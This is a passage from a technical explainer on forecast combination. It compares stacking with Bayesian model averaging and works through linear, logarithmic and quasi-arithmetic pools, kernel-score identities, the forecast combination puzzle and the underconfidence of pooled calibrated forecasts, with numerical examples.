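This formula is quadratic in the weights. Between any two sets of weights, the changes a_j sum to zero, and L is negative definite, so Σ Σ a_j a_l B_jl can't be positive. The score is therefore linear or bends downwards along the straight line between them, and any local maximum is also a global one. Maximising the score subject to weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 is a convex quadratic programme, which ordinary software solves quickly and reliably.

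For the CRPS, you can see this without the general formula. The pool's cumulative distribution function is a weighted average of the members' functions, and the score is minus the integral of a squared gap. With two models, the solution is a single fraction:

w = average of ∫(1{x ≥ y} − F_B)(F_A − F_B) dx ÷ average of ∫(F_A − F_B)² dx

If the fraction is below 0 or above 1, the best weight is 0 or 1 respectively. The Brier version of the formula has no integral. Suppose one model always forecasts a 60% chance of rain, another always forecasts 20%, and it rains on half the days. The best weight on the first model is then (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.4 / 0.4² = 0.75, as found earlier.

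With ten models, the B's and c's amount to 65 different numbers, however many cases there are. Allen and colleagues point out that the cases can be weighted differently, for example to emphasise recent ones, and that the outcomes needn't be single numbers. With the energy score, pooling joint forecasts of several quantities becomes the same kind of programme.

This shortcut isn't available for the logarithmic score, because it is not a kernel score. Any local maximum of its objective is also a global maximum, because the logarithm of a weighted sum is concave in the weights. But the objective can't be reduced to a small table, so with ten models and 1,600 cases you have to keep all 16,000 densities and improve the weights step by step. One simple method is to multiply each model's weight at each step by the average ratio of the model's density to the pool's density. In the four-outcome example,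 A's weight starts at 0.5, goes to 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73, and converges to 0.774, where the average ratio is 1.

The logarithmic objective depends on the ratio of each model's density to the pool's, so a case to which the pool gives almost no density has a very large effect on the weights. If only one model gave any density to an observed outcome, maximising the logarithmic score must give that model a positive weight, but maximising a kernel score may give it none.

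### Tests of stacking against BMA

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and on real data. In the simplest test, the outcomes came from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, …, 8, so none matched the true distribution. The researchers varied the number of observations from 3 to 200 and repeated the simulation 500 times, testing on 200 new outcomes each time. Stacking with the logarithmic score did better than BMA except with very few observations.

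The gap with unlimited data can be calculated from the design. BMA ends up putting all its weight on the curve centred on 3, which loses 0.08 nats per forecast compared with the truth. The best pool puts about 62% of its weight on that curve and 38% on the one centred on 4, and loses about 0.011 nats. It can't match the truth exactly, because a mixture of the two curves is wider than either.

They also added copies of the curve centred on 4 to the list, keeping the number of observations at 15. In theory, copies make no difference to stacking, because they add no new pools. In BMA, each copy adds to the prior probability of the same forecast. With 15 typical observations, the curve centred on 3 leads by only about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of the curve centred on 4 are enough to overtake it. BMA's scores fell as copies were added, while stacking's hardly changed. Other researchers have proposed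 priors that divide the probability among similar models, but you then have to decide which models are similar.

The same simulation shows why it matters that the score is strictly proper. The older form of stacking minimises the squared error of the pooled mean. A pool with 60% on the curve centred on 3 and 40% on the one centred on 4 has a mean of 3.4. A pool with 66% on the curve centred on 1 and 34% on the one centred on 8 has almost the same mean, but its two humps are far apart. Both pools therefore have almost the same squared error, and the older method produced broad, oddly shaped forecasts even though their means were good.

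The next test used regression models. The outcome depended weakly on each of 15 variables, which together explained 80% of its variance. The number of observations ranged from 5 to 200, with 100 repetitions. When each candidate model used only one variable, none matched the process that generated the data, and stacking scored best at every sample size. BMA beat picking a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the data grew.

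When model k used the first k variables, the largest model was the true one. With plenty of data, every method put all its weight on that model except BMA and the choice of a single model by its BMA weight. BMA's guarantee didn't apply, even though the true model was among the candidates, because it is an average over parameter values drawn from the prior, and the prior didn't reflect how the simulation had set those values. Stacking was unstable with very little data, and leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

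Another alternative is to fit one large mixture model, which estimates the weights and the parameters together. In a test with three one-variable models and at most 50 observations, stacking also beat the mixture model, which took about 30 times as long to run.

In one real example, eight models predicted which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with unsafe levels of arsenic in their wells would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model with smooth curves for arsenic level and distance to a safe well, and almost none to the most complicated model. It also gave a weight of 0.09 to the simplest model, although the flexible model includes it as a special case. The flexible model gave erratic predictions for households very close to a safe well, and the simplest model smoothed these out.

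The other example used 94 observations on US Senate elections and 48 regression models. Two of the predictors were closely related measures of a candidate's ideological advantage, and no model contained both. Stacking put almost no weight on any model that contained the first measure, whereas pseudo-BMA+ gave some weight to every model. The truth isn't known here, so these weights can't show which method is right.

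The simulated comparisons used the logarithmic score both to choose the stacking weights and to judge the results. In a comment printed with Yao and colleagues' paper, Bertrand Clarke asked whether that was the right way to assess the method. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide gave an example where the choice of assessment matters. Half of their 50 data points were (0, 0), and the others had a random x between −1 and 1 and a y drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, so the best prediction of y is 0 everywhere. They combined 30 polynomial models of increasing flexibility. BMA's average prediction swung wildly, and stacking's swung less. A modified form of BMA, which raises the likelihoods to a power below 1, stayed close to 0. Stacking needed about 80 data points to do as well, and BMA needed about 120.

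They explain that averaging many bad parameter values can give a predictive distribution with a good logarithmic score, because the mixture has a useful shape even though its mean is far off. They accept that stacking works well for someone whose predictions will be judged by the logarithmic score. Their evidence against stacking is weakened because they kept only the samples on which the importance-sampling diagnostic was at most 0.5, which they acknowledge may bias the result. Still, their evidence is a good reason to stack with the score you care about.

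They also suspect that stacking will keep giving weight to unnecessarily large models when a smaller listed model is true, much as leave-one-out sometimes keeps choosing the larger of two nested models. If so, stacking weights are a poor guide to which model is true.

### Weights that vary with the inputs

A single set of weights is a compromise when different models are good in different conditions, as in the two-season example. Stacking separately within each group of cases lets the weights vary between groups, but makes them very noisy in small groups. For example, if a group has five cases and one model happens to score best on all of them, that model gets all the weight.

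*Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2022) offers a compromise. With two models and several groups, Yao writes model 1's weight in group j as

w_j = exp(α_j)/(1 + exp(α_j))

and gives the α's a common bell-shaped prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which the data also inform. If σ is 0, every group has the same weight, as in ordinary stacking. If σ is very large, each group is on its own. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, about two thirds of the groups have weights between 38% and 62%. With σ = 3, the range is 5% to 95%. Groups with little data stay close to the common value and groups with a lot of data can move away from it. The same idea works for continuous inputs and for weights that change over time, and Yao mentions an application to election polls.

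### Priors on the weights

You can also put a prior on ordinary stacking weights and update it with the rule from focused Bayesian prediction, applied to pools and their held-out scores:

new density of w ∝ prior density of w × exp(λ × total score of the pool with weights w)

Statisticians call the resulting distribution over weights a Gibbs posterior. The constant λ takes the place of k in the earlier rule.

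In the four-outcome example, with a uniform prior, the logarithmic score and λ = 1, the density is proportional to (0.1 + 0.3w)³(0.4 − 0.35w). It peaks at 0.774 but has a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The forecast is linear in the weights, so averaging over this distribution gives the same forecast as using a weight of 0.63. Four cases are too few to move the mean far from equal weights. Repeating the data ten times reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1 and moves the mean closer to the peak. As data accumulate, this distribution concentrates on the best mixture, whereas BMA concentrates on the best single model.

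A prior on the weights can also favour using few models. Yao and colleagues recommend a stronger prior when the list of models is long, since the weights are otherwise hard to estimate. Yao advises against long lists of weak models and prefers to build one larger model that includes them.

### Weights over parameter values

A single model with an unknown parameter is like an infinite list of models, one for each value. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats it as BMA treats a list, and so it usually ends on the single value that fits best, even when no value fits well. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, choose the distribution Q over parameter values to maximise

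(λ/n) Σ S(P_Q, xᵢ) − KL(Q‖Π)

Here P_Q is the pool of all the model's forecasts, weighted by Q. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the prior Π, which keeps Q close to Π when there is little evidence. The usual Bayesian posterior solves the same problem with the logarithmic score and λ = n, except that the average score of the individual forecasts replaces the score of the pool. That average is highest when all the weight is on the best individual forecast, but the score of a pool can be higher when the weight is spread out.

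Suppose the model is a bell curve with unknown centre and a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. With enough data, ordinary updating settles on one centre, and the forecast's expected score is 0.81 nats below that of the true distribution. The alternative method can spread the centres in a bell curve with a standard deviation of √3, which reproduces the true distribution exactly. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the forecast would already be too wide, and spreading the centres would widen it further. The best Q would then put all its weight on one centre, even though the model is wrong.

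McLatchie and colleagues show that their posterior concentrates on the true parameter value when there is one, and otherwise approaches the distribution that predicts best. They see this as closer to how scientists think, because more of the same data that a model can't explain shouldn't make anyone more confident in that model. Their method takes more computation than ordinary Bayesian updating, which only multiplies the old posterior by a new factor. Q generally has no explicit formula, and the problem has to be solved again for each new observation.

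### Several scores at once

A user may care about more than one score. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, chose pool weights for shops that must decide how much stock to hold. They used 28,903 daily sales series from a Walmart data set in which about 60% of the values are zero. They pooled four forecasts for each series, chose the weights on 56 days of data and tested them on the next 28 days.

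The shop orders enough to meet demand with a stated probability, called the service level. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 4, 9 or 19, which makes the best service level 80%, 90% or 95%. The negative of this cost is a proper score, but it depends on only one point of the forecast distribution. Wang and colleagues scored the whole distribution with a version of the CRPS for whole numbers.

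They chose weights to optimise the forecast score alone, cost alone, and both together. In another version, they replaced cost with two objectives, unsold stock and unmet demand. With several objectives there is usually no single best set of weights, so they searched for sets where improving one objective would worsen another. From these they chose the set whose results were closest to an ideal point where every objective is at its best. The table gives the results for a service level of 95%.

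| Forecast | Forecast score (higher is better) | Inventory cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson model alone | −1.129 | 129.1 |
| Equal weights | −1.186 | 124.5 |
| Weights for forecast score | −1.161 | 124.9 |
| Weights for cost | −1.751 | 121.6 |
| Weights for score and cost | −1.135 | 122.3 |
| Weights for score, stock and unmet demand | −1.123 | 121.9 |

Choosing the weights to minimise cost alone saved 2.6% compared with choosing them for the forecast score, but made the forecast score much worse. Scoring a medical risk model at only a few thresholds carries the same danger. Using several objectives kept almost all of the saving without this damage to the forecast score.

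The weights chosen to optimise the forecast score had a worse forecast score on the test days than the Poisson model alone and the two sets of weights chosen for several objectives. Fifty-six days of mostly zero sales may be too few to estimate the weights well, and the additional objectives may have made the estimates more stable. At the 80% service level, the Poisson model alone had the lowest cost, 64.6, compared with 65.2 to 65.8 for the pools.

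## Which combination formula each score favours

Stacking and BMA both choose the weights of a linear pool. Suppose instead that the weights are settled, perhaps because you trust the members equally, as with the three earlier hurricane forecasts for Miami of 10%, 25% and 70%. The best formula for combining the forecasts depends on what the weights mean, and it may not be the obvious choice, a weighted average.

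### When one of the members is right

Suppose the weights are probabilities, so that you believe member i's forecast is the true process with probability wᵢ. If you announce P and member i is right, your expected score is S(P, Pᵢ). Your overall expected score is therefore

w₁S(P, P₁) + … + w_K S(P, P_K)

Each term averages S(P, y) over the outcomes, using the probabilities in Pᵢ. If you collect the terms for a single outcome y, S(P, y) is multiplied by w₁P₁(y) + … + w_K P_K(y), which is the linear pool's probability of y. The sum is therefore the expected score of P when the outcome comes from the linear pool. Under a proper score, no forecast has a higher expected score than the distribution the outcome comes from, so the best announcement is the linear pool.

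The derivation assumes only that the score is proper, so the Brier score, the logarithmic score and any score built from users' costs all lead to 35% for the hurricane.

But the derivation relies on the strong belief that the chance of a hit is exactly 10%, 25% or 70%. With three weather models that share much of their data, it is more likely that all are somewhat wrong than that one is exactly right. The weights then express how much you trust each model, and the derivation no longer applies.

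### Averaging slopes

Neyman and Roughgarden let the score determine the formula. For a yes/no event, their *quasi-arithmetic pool* is the forecast p* at which the slope of the score's convex curve G is the weighted average of the slopes at the members' forecasts:

G′(p*) = w₁G′(p₁) + … + w_K G′(p_K)

For the Brier score, the slope is 2p − 1. Averaging these slopes is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the result is the linear pool.

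For the logarithmic score the slope is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The three hurricane forecasts have log odds of −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85. Their average is −0.82, which corresponds to a probability of 30.7%. With any number of outcomes, the formula for this score is the *logarithmic pool*, a weighted geometric average of the probabilities:

P(y) = c × P₁(y)^w₁ × … × P_K(y)^w_K

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the hurricane, the geometric average of 10%, 25% and 70% is 0.260, and that of 90%, 75% and 30% is 0.587. Dividing each by their sum, 0.847, gives 30.7% and 69.3%.

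Other scores give other answers from the same three forecasts.

| Score | Curve G(p) | Pool of 10%, 25% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 38.0% |
| Brier | −p(1 − p) | 35.0% |
| Logarithmic | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 30.7% |
| Log-barrier | −ln p − ln(1 − p) | 22.2% |

The cost thresholds explain the order. Between two probabilities, the slope of G rises by the total weight of the users whose thresholds lie between them. Averaging slopes is therefore like averaging positions on a ruler stretched so that two probabilities are far apart if many users would act differently on them. The logarithmic score stretches the ruler near 0 and 1, which moves the 10% forecast further from the middle and lowers the pooled forecast. The last score in the table stretches the ends even more, while the spherical score stretches the middle.

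Neyman and Roughgarden also prove a converse for yes/no events. Any formula that meets certain conditions is the quasi-arithmetic pool of some proper score. The conditions require that unanimous members keep their common forecast, that moving weight to a higher forecast raises the result, and that the order and grouping in which you combine members don't affect the result. The median fails the grouping condition and isn't the quasi-arithmetic pool of any proper score. The median of 10%, 25% and 70% is 25%, but if you first replace each of the two lower forecasts with their median, 17.5%, the result is 17.5%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts made by language models, uses the median alongside the average probability and the average log odds.

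### A gain that is the same whatever happens

The main argument for averaging slopes is a guarantee. Define the gain of a forecast as its score minus the weighted average of the members' scores:

u(P, y) = S(P, y) − Σ wᵢ S(Pᵢ, y)

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool has the highest worst-case gain of any forecast. Its gain is the same for every outcome and is positive unless all the members agree.

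If the hurricane hits, the three models get Brier scores of −0.8100, −0.5625 and −0.0900, which average −0.4875. The pooled forecast of 35% gets −0.4225, which is 0.065 higher. If the hurricane misses, the models average −0.1875 and the pooled forecast gets −0.1225, again 0.065 higher.

| Announced | Brier gain, hit | Brier gain, miss | Logarithmic gain, hit | Logarithmic gain, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
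| 35% (linear pool) | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.299 | 0.102 |
| 30.7% (logarithmic pool) | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 25% (median) | −0.075 | 0.125 | −0.038 | 0.245 |

Under the logarithmic score, the gain is the constant ln c, because the logarithm of the pool's probability is ln c plus the weighted average of the logarithms of the members' probabilities. In the example, the gain is −ln 0.847 = 0.166.

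The general proof uses the tangents to G. The tangent at each member's forecast meets the two ends of the graph at that member's scores for the two outcomes. The weighted average of these tangents is another straight line, whose ends are the members' average scores. It lies below the curve because all the tangents do. Moving this line straight up, without tilting it, makes it touch the curve where the two have the same slope, which is at p*. The line is then the tangent at p*, so its ends are the pool's scores. Both ends have risen by the same amount, which is the gain. In the Brier example, the average line runs from −0.1875 to −0.4875 and touches the curve at 35% after rising by 0.065.

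No other forecast can guarantee as much. One that did would score at least as well as p* on both outcomes, and therefore on average when the outcome is drawn from p*, which is impossible under a strictly proper score.

Neyman and Roughgarden interpret the gain as a contractor's profit. The contractor is paid for a forecast according to its score and buys the members' opinions, paying each member its weight times its score. The quasi-arithmetic pool then gives the highest guaranteed profit.

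The guarantee means that when a client pays several forecasters directly, they can gain by colluding. If the three hurricane forecasters all announce 35% instead of their real opinions, their combined Brier payment rises by 0.195 whether or not the hurricane hits. Neyman and Roughgarden credit Chun and Shachter with showing in 2011 that forecasters of a yes/no event can collude like this under any shared proper score. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that a client who expects collusion should pay by the score whose pool the client wants.

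### The least total divergence

The quasi-arithmetic pool is also the distribution X that minimises

Σ wᵢ d(Pᵢ, X)

This is the average loss the members would incur by announcing their own forecasts if X were the true process, and the pool is the X that minimises it.

You can also swap the arguments and minimise Σ wᵢ d(X, Pᵢ), the average loss from announcing X if one of the members is right. Someone who believes the mixture faces the same problem, so the answer is the linear pool for every proper score. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the 30.7% forecast has a lower average divergence than the 35% forecast in the first direction (0.166 against 0.171) but a higher one in the second (0.152 against 0.148).

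The divergence of a kernel score is the same in both directions, so the two problems are the same and both give the linear pool. Krüger proves this for every kernel score when the number of possible outcomes is finite, however large. That covers forecasts made up of simulation runs, including joint forecasts of several quantities scored with the energy score.

For continuous quantities, the two formulas can give very different forecasts. The linear pool of the bell curves centred on 15°C and 25°C has two humps, but their equal-weight logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 20°C with the same standard deviation of 2°C. The logarithmic pool puts most of its probability where neither member put much. Even so, its logarithmic score is 3.125 nats higher than the members' average at every temperature.

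Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Interpretable Ensembles*, propose another formula for ordered or continuous outcomes. They pass each member's cumulative probabilities through the inverse of a fixed cumulative distribution, average the results and transform back. If the fixed distribution is normal, pooling normal forecasts always gives a normal forecast. If it is logistic, the method averages log odds at every threshold, as the logarithmic pool does for a single yes/no event. They aim to keep the members' structure so that people can still interpret the combined model. On several public data sets, the method predicted about as well as ordinary averaging.

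### Extreme forecasts and how you divide the outcomes

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one expert is very confident. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give the example of combining forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden consider 3% more sensible if both experts are calibrated, because the first must have strong evidence and the second has none.

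In another of their examples, one expert gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Each has nearly ruled out a different outcome. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.98%.

That example also shows that the logarithmic pool's answer can depend, awkwardly, on how the outcomes are grouped. If you merge the first two outcomes into one category, "not the third", both experts still give the third outcome 49.98%, but the logarithmic pool now gives it 49.98% too, instead of 94.6%. With more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only formula that keeps unanimous forecasts and also bases the probability of each event solely on what the members said about that event.

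The logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same forecast whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two equally weighted members give rain 20% and 60%, and a cloud appears that is twice as likely on a wet day as on a dry one. Updating the linear pool of 40% gives 57.1%, but updating each member and then averaging gives 54.2%. The logarithmic pool gives 55.1% in either order.

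Logarithmic pooling, which averages log odds on yes/no questions, gives confident forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and this can help or hurt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs an AI forecasting system five times on each question and combines the results. If four runs give 95% and a failed run gives 50%, the average probability is 86%, while averaging log odds gives 91%. But if the fifth run wrongly gives one in a million, the average probability is 76%, while averaging log odds gives only 40%. In the paper's tests, averaging log odds didn't consistently beat averaging probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden cite other studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts, so the evidence doesn't settle which method is better for every group of forecasters.

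If any member with positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever the others think. But if one such member is certain that an event will happen and another is certain that it won't, the pool is undefined.

### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the slope becomes a gradient with one component per outcome, and only the differences between components matter. For the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, there is always a distribution whose gradient is the average of the members' gradients. For other scores, there may be no such distribution.

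For the score with G(P) = Σp³, the gradient has components 3p². Two equally weighted members who are certain of different outcomes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), therefore have an average gradient of (1.5, 1.5, 0). No distribution has this gradient, even up to a constant added to all three components, because it would have to give each of the first two outcomes a probability of at least 0.7, and the total would be above 1.

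Neyman and Roughgarden solve this by defining the pool as the forecast with the least total divergence, which always exists. In the example, it is 50%, 50% and 0%. They left open whether this is always the forecast with the highest worst-case gain. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that it is, for any number of outcomes. The gain is the same for every outcome that the pool gives a positive probability, and it can be higher for the others. In the example, the gain is 0.75 for the first two outcomes and 1.5 for the third.

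### A guarantee against the members

The gain compares the pool with its members and doesn't depend on the true process, so it is 0.065 for the hurricane models whether they are good or bad. If the true chance is 10%, the first model is exactly right, and the 35% pool's expected Brier score is 0.0625 lower than that model's. The guarantee still holds, because the 70% model brings the members' average score well below the pool's.

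Neyman relates the theorem to the worst-case method of Grünwald and Dawid. If you allow every possible process and maximise the worst-case Brier or logarithmic score, the best forecast of a yes/no event is always 50%, whatever the members' opinions. Subtracting the members' average score makes the forecast depend on their opinions. The result is a sensible compromise for someone who knows nothing about which member is right or how their errors are related.

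Someone who knows more about the truth should use that knowledge. In the temperature example, if one of the two bell curves is the truth, the logarithmic pool's expected logarithmic score is 3.125 nats below the best possible, and the linear pool's is about 0.68 below. If the truth is a bell curve centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the logarithmic pool is exactly right and the linear pool scores about 1.7 nats below the best possible. The better formula therefore depends on the truth, even under the same score. With enough past outcomes, you can estimate each formula's expected score and pick the formula with the higher one, as you would for any other pair of forecasts.

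For a yes/no event, a quasi-arithmetic pool also always stays within the range of the forecasts it combines. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that the right forecast can lie outside that range, since when two experts reach the same low probability from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify a lower one.

### Learning the weights

Matching the formula to the score makes it easier to learn the weights from experience. Any two sets of weights produce two pools, and averaging the weights produces a third, whose slope is the average of the first two pools' slopes. The third pool is therefore the equal-weight quasi-arithmetic pool of the first two, so by the theorem its score is at least the average of theirs, whatever the outcome. This makes the score a concave function of the weights for every outcome, so a search that only moves uphill can't get stuck at a local maximum below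 the global one.

A combination formula that doesn't match the score can do worse than the members' average score. Suppose two members forecast 10% and 50% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are −0.81 and −0.25, an average of −0.53. The equal-weight logarithmic pool is 25%, which scores −0.5625, worse than the average. The equal-weight linear pool is 30%, which scores −0.49.

Pooling a forecast with 50%, using the formula that matches the score, makes it less extreme. Moving a 2% forecast halfway gives 26% under the Brier score and 12.5% under the logarithmic score. Neyman uses concavity to connect this adjustment to another idea of overconfidence, scoring lower than one's own forecasts imply. For a yes/no event and a score that treats both outcomes alike, a forecaster's total is lower than expected from their forecasts exactly when moving the forecasts toward 50% in this way, by some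 amount, would have raised it.

Concavity also lets an aggregator learn the weights as the outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the aggregator moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have raised the score most, then returns to the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The steps shrink over time. Regret is the difference between the total score of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, and the aggregator's total. For a bounded score, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the regret after T forecasts from m members is at most

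3M√(mT)

where M is the greatest length of the gradient of G. The bound holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to do the most damage. It also compares the aggregator with the best weighted pool, which can be much better than the best single member. For three members, a yes/no event and the Brier score, M is about 0.71. The bound is then 0.037 per forecast after 10,000 forecasts. After 100 it is 0.37, which is no use, since announcing 50% every time never scores below −0.25.

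The logarithmic score isn't bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show that no method can give a similar guarantee for this pool without further assumptions. Suppose the aggregator starts by giving the first of two experts at least half the weight. That expert gives an event a probability of e^(−T), the other gives it 50%, and the event happens. The pool's probability is about e^(−T/2) or lower, so the aggregator loses at least about T/2 nats. If the second expert is then certain and right every time, the best weights in hindsight lose only 0.69 nats in total, and the aggregator can never make up the difference.

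The example needs an expert who gives an event almost no probability just before it happens. Calibrated experts rarely do that, and if all the experts are calibrated, Neyman and Roughgarden's algorithm keeps the expected regret to the order of √T log T. The bound still holds if experts understate probabilities by at most a constant factor. Vovk and Watkins showed in 1998 that the regret of a linear pool under the logarithmic score need only grow like log T, with no assumption about calibration. An aggregator judged by the logarithmic score who doubts the experts' calibration therefore has a reason to prefer the linear pool, even though the logarithmic pool matches the score.

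## What a combination gains over its members and how its calibration suffers

Under a kernel score such as the Brier score or the CRPS, a linear pool scores better than its members do on average, and the gain is the same whatever the outcome, in line with the worst-case theorem. The size of the gain depends on how much the members disagree. Disagreement also makes the pool's probabilities too cautious, so pooling can improve the score while worsening calibration.

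### The gain equals the disagreement

A kernel score is the sum of two terms, ½E[L(X, X′)] and −E[L(X, y)]. Only −E[L(X, y)] depends on the outcome. It is a plain average over draws from the forecast, so the pool's value is the weighted average of the members' values, and it cancels when you subtract the members' average score from the pool's. This leaves

½ Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ B_ij − ½ Σ wᵢ B_ii

where B_ij is the average value of L between a draw from member i and an independent draw from member j. Because the weights sum to 1, you can write Σ wᵢ B_ii as Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ (½B_ii + ½B_jj). Each pair of members then contributes its divergence, B_ij − ½B_ii − ½B_jj, and the result is the identity that Krüger proves for every kernel score:

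pool's score = members' average score + D

D = Σ wᵢ wⱼ d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ), counting each pair of members once

D is the disagreement. It also equals the weighted average divergence between the members and the pool.

Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of rain, another gives 60%, and you weight them equally. If it rains, their Brier scores are −0.64 and −0.16, which average −0.40, while the pooled forecast of 40% scores −0.36. If it stays dry, the members average −0.20 and the pool scores −0.16. The gain is 0.04 either way, which matches the formula, ½ × ½ × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04. For the two temperature forecasts centred on 15°C and 25°C, the pool's CRPS is about 1.94°C better than the members' average, whatever the temperature turns out to be.

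You can therefore work out the gain before you know the outcome. The logarithmic score has no such identity for the linear pool, so the pool's gain depends on the outcome, as it did in the hurricane example.

### When equal weights are best

Averaging the identity over many occasions shows that the pool's expected score is the weighted average of the members' expected scores plus their expected disagreement. Good weights are therefore higher for members that score well, but are also spread over members that differ from one another.

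Krüger shows that equal weights are best if all members have the same expected score and every pair has the same expected divergence, δ. The expected gain is then

δ(1 − Σ wᵢ²)/2

which is largest when the weights are equal. It is 0.25δ with two members, 0.4δ with five and 0.45δ with ten, and it never reaches 0.5δ, so the first few members bring most of the benefit. With only two members, there is only one pair, so equal expected scores are enough.

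The identity also implies that giving a new member a small weight raises the pool's expected score if the member's expected score is below the pool's by less than its expected divergence from the pool. Under the Brier score, a small weight on a model that scores 0.03 below the pool helps if its forecasts typically differ from the pool's by 20 percentage points, because the divergence is then about 0.2² = 0.04.

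### Why fitted weights often disappoint

Weights fitted to past data often fail to beat equal weights, even though members are rarely equally good. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review fifty years of research, mostly on point forecasts, and report that simple averages are very hard to beat. In the M4 competition of 2018, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The identity applies to this research too, because the negative squared error of a forecast's mean is a kernel score.

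For two members, let g be the difference between their expected scores and δ their expected divergence. The best weight on the better member is ½ + g/(2δ), capped at 1. A weight that differs from the best one by e lowers the expected score by δe². Equal weights differ from the best weight by g/(2δ), so fitted weights do better on average only if their estimation error is typically smaller than that.

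Suppose the true chance of rain is 45% every day and two models always forecast 20% and 60%. The best weight on the 60% model is 0.625, which improves the average Brier score by only 0.0025 per day over equal weights. The weight fitted to n days has a standard error of about 1.24/√n, which falls below 0.125, the difference between the best weight and equal weights, only after about 100 days. Until then, equal weights do better on average than fitted weights.

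It is also hard to show that fitted weights have helped. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that when two combinations use the same models with different weights, the variability of the models can easily hide large differences due to the weights. A standard test may therefore miss a real improvement.

Krüger simulated outcomes by adding three hidden quantities and noise. Each of three forecasters saw one of the quantities and announced the correct distribution given what they saw. He fitted constant weights to 16 or 125 past outcomes and tested them on 100 new ones, repeating this 1,000 times. The table gives the average CRPS. A forecaster who knew all three quantities would have averaged −0.68.

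| Forecast | Members equally good | Third member about 12% better | Third member about 30% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third member alone | −1.05 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| Equal weights | −0.96 | −0.98 to −0.99 | −1.09 |
| Weights fitted to 16 outcomes | −0.99 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Weights fitted to 125 outcomes | −0.96 | −0.97 | −0.98 |

Equal weights perform badly only when one member is much better than the others. When the difference is moderate, 125 outcomes are just enough to make fitting the weights worthwhile.

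Krüger then forecast two measures of US inflation jointly. One member combined the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the survey's past errors, and the other was a statistical model of the two series. He fitted the weights to the previous 16 quarters. The table gives the average energy score for forecasts made from late 1998 onwards.

| Forecast | Current quarter | One year ahead |
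|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.10 | −1.83 |
| Statistical model | −1.47 | −1.67 |
| Equal weights | −1.19 | −1.70 |
| Fitted weights | −1.10 | −1.76 |

Fitting the weights improved the score for the current quarter and worsened it a year ahead, but neither difference was statistically significant. The equal-weight pool beat its members' average score at both horizons, as it must, but did not beat the better member. For the current quarter, disagreement usually made up about 7% of the penalty that the pool's own probabilities implied. It jumped to 47% at the end of 2008 and 52% in the spring of 2020, when the survey's respondents knew about the crisis but the model's forecasts didn't reflect it. When Krüger let the weights vary with the size of the disagreement, the pool scored −1.11 for the current quarter and −1.74 a year ahead, almost the same as with constant fitted weights.

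In his other study, he forecast the US dollar's exchange rate against four currencies. Each of the ten members used a different length of recent history, from one year to ten, as its forecast distribution. Over 550 days, weights that varied with disagreement tended to score best on the CRPS, but the gains were tiny. For the Canadian dollar, where the gains were statistically significant, the score rose from −0.1824 with equal weights to −0.1799. Equal weights tended to do better on squared error.

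### Why pools of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The implied score of a forecast P is G(P), its expected score if the outcome really comes from P. For a kernel score, G(P) is −½E[L(X, X′)], the negative of the term that pooling raises by D. Pooling therefore lowers the implied score by D and raises the actual score by the same amount.

Krüger calls a forecaster realistic if their actual score matches, on average, the score their own probabilities imply. If all the members are realistic, the pool scores better on average than its own probabilities imply, by twice the expected disagreement. He calls such a forecast underconfident.

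Suppose two forecasters see independent signals, each equally likely to point to wet or dry weather. The chance of rain is 90% if both signals point to wet, 50% if they conflict and 10% if both point to dry. Each forecaster sees only one signal and should say 70% if it points to wet and 30% if it points to dry. Both are then calibrated.

| Signals | Forecasts | Equal-weight pool | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
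| Both wet | 70%, 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Conflicting | 70%, 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Both dry | 30%, 30% | 30% | 10% |

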